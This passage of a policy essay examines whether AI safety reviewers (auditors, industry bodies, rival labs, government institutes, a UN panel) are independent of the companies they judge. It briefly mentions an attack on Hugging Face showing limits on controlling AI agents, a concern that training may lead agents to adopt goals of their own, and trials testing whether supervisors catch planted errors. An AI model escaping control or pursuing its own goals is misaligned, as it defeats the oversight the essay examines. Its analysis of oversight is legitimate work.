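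Board members may not be much more independent than the auditors. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, for example, so directors who displease him may lose their seats.

In *The AI control gap* (2026), the analyst Dave Vellante calls the commitments a good start but notes that the accord gives no public authority the right to inspect or penalise a company. The government had reasons to accept mild terms. Trump wanted the industry to expand quickly, and AI executives were among the largest donors to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports him. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, and his wife gave the committee $25 million in 2025. The donation makes the government a less convincing guarantor of the companies' promises, though it does not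 prove that the companies bought lenient treatment.

### A standards body for the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body to test advanced models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which American stockbrokers fund and a government agency supervises. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body by September.

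A shared body could apply the same tests to every company and choose the testers, so that no company could look for a lenient one. But its members would share an interest in tests they can all pass, and the largest could favour requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford. The stockbrokers' body can fine its members and expel them from the business. An AI body without similar powers, or without a government agency to supervise it, would be closer to a trade association.

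Musk has suggested that AI companies, including Chinese ones, test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's in 2025. A rival is a promising reviewer because it has the necessary skill and a motive to find faults. However, two companies that test each other repeatedly may both become lenient, since each knows the other will test it next.

OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that would require leading developers to have outside evaluators work inside the company. Rubio-Licht quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, who warns that evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. She wants companies to be required to fix what the evaluators find. In Gujarat, the most polluting plants responded to their auditors because the regulator could close them.

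### Reviewers with stakes of their own

METR discloses in a footnote to its report that it depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It says this affected some of its decisions about drafting, editing and redactions, but it stands by its conclusions. The admission is credible because an evaluator gains little by making it. Evaluators who do not mention this pressure probably face it too.

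Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so the institutes don't depend on companies' fees, but governments want AI to succeed. Ten members, including Britain, the United States and the EU, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which used to have "AI Safety Institutes" in its name. Its guidance for outside evaluators, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), calls them "crucial to supporting trusted adoption of advanced AI". Good evaluations can support adoption only if evaluators are equally free to conclude that nobody should adopt a system yet.

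In September 2026 a dispute arose over the UN General Assembly's scientific panel of 40 experts from around the world. On 21 September the panel published its assessment of the Hugging Face attack, concluding that stopping the attack gives no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents (UN, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Four days later, Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had helped finance OpenAI and Anthropic.

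The panel was poorly prepared for this criticism. Governments created it without deciding how it would set its rules of procedure, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has a procedure for making rules on conflicts of interest. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* adds that the AI panel must show that it is independent of the governments that appoint its members.

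It is hard to predict which way the donors' interests would push the panel. An investor in Anthropic might welcome criticism of OpenAI, while an investor in both might prefer a reassuring report. The ties matter less for findings that outsiders can check. Anyone can compare the panel's statement that the attack showed a neglect of basic security with what OpenAI and Hugging Face have published. The panel's graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, depends more on the experts' judgement, so their independence matters more there.

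Defenders of such reviewers can reply that only people close to the industry have the skill and access to judge it. Brundage and colleagues partly agree, because many experts own shares in AI companies and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. Former employees of privately held companies may also be unable to sell their shares quickly.

This is a good argument for letting such experts take part, but not for letting the company under review select them, pay them or edit their report. An expert with ties to the industry can work for a lead auditor who has none and be paid from a common fund. Insiders need not have better access than outsiders, since a company can grant access to anyone and a law could require it to do so.

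Some of the most useful tests of human oversight require little knowledge of how AI models work. They might measure whether supervisors notice planted errors, or how long supervisors take to stop an agent at four in the morning. A company could hire people who run such trials in aviation or nuclear power. They would need help from AI specialists to design realistic errors, but they could time the responses and count the missed errors themselves.
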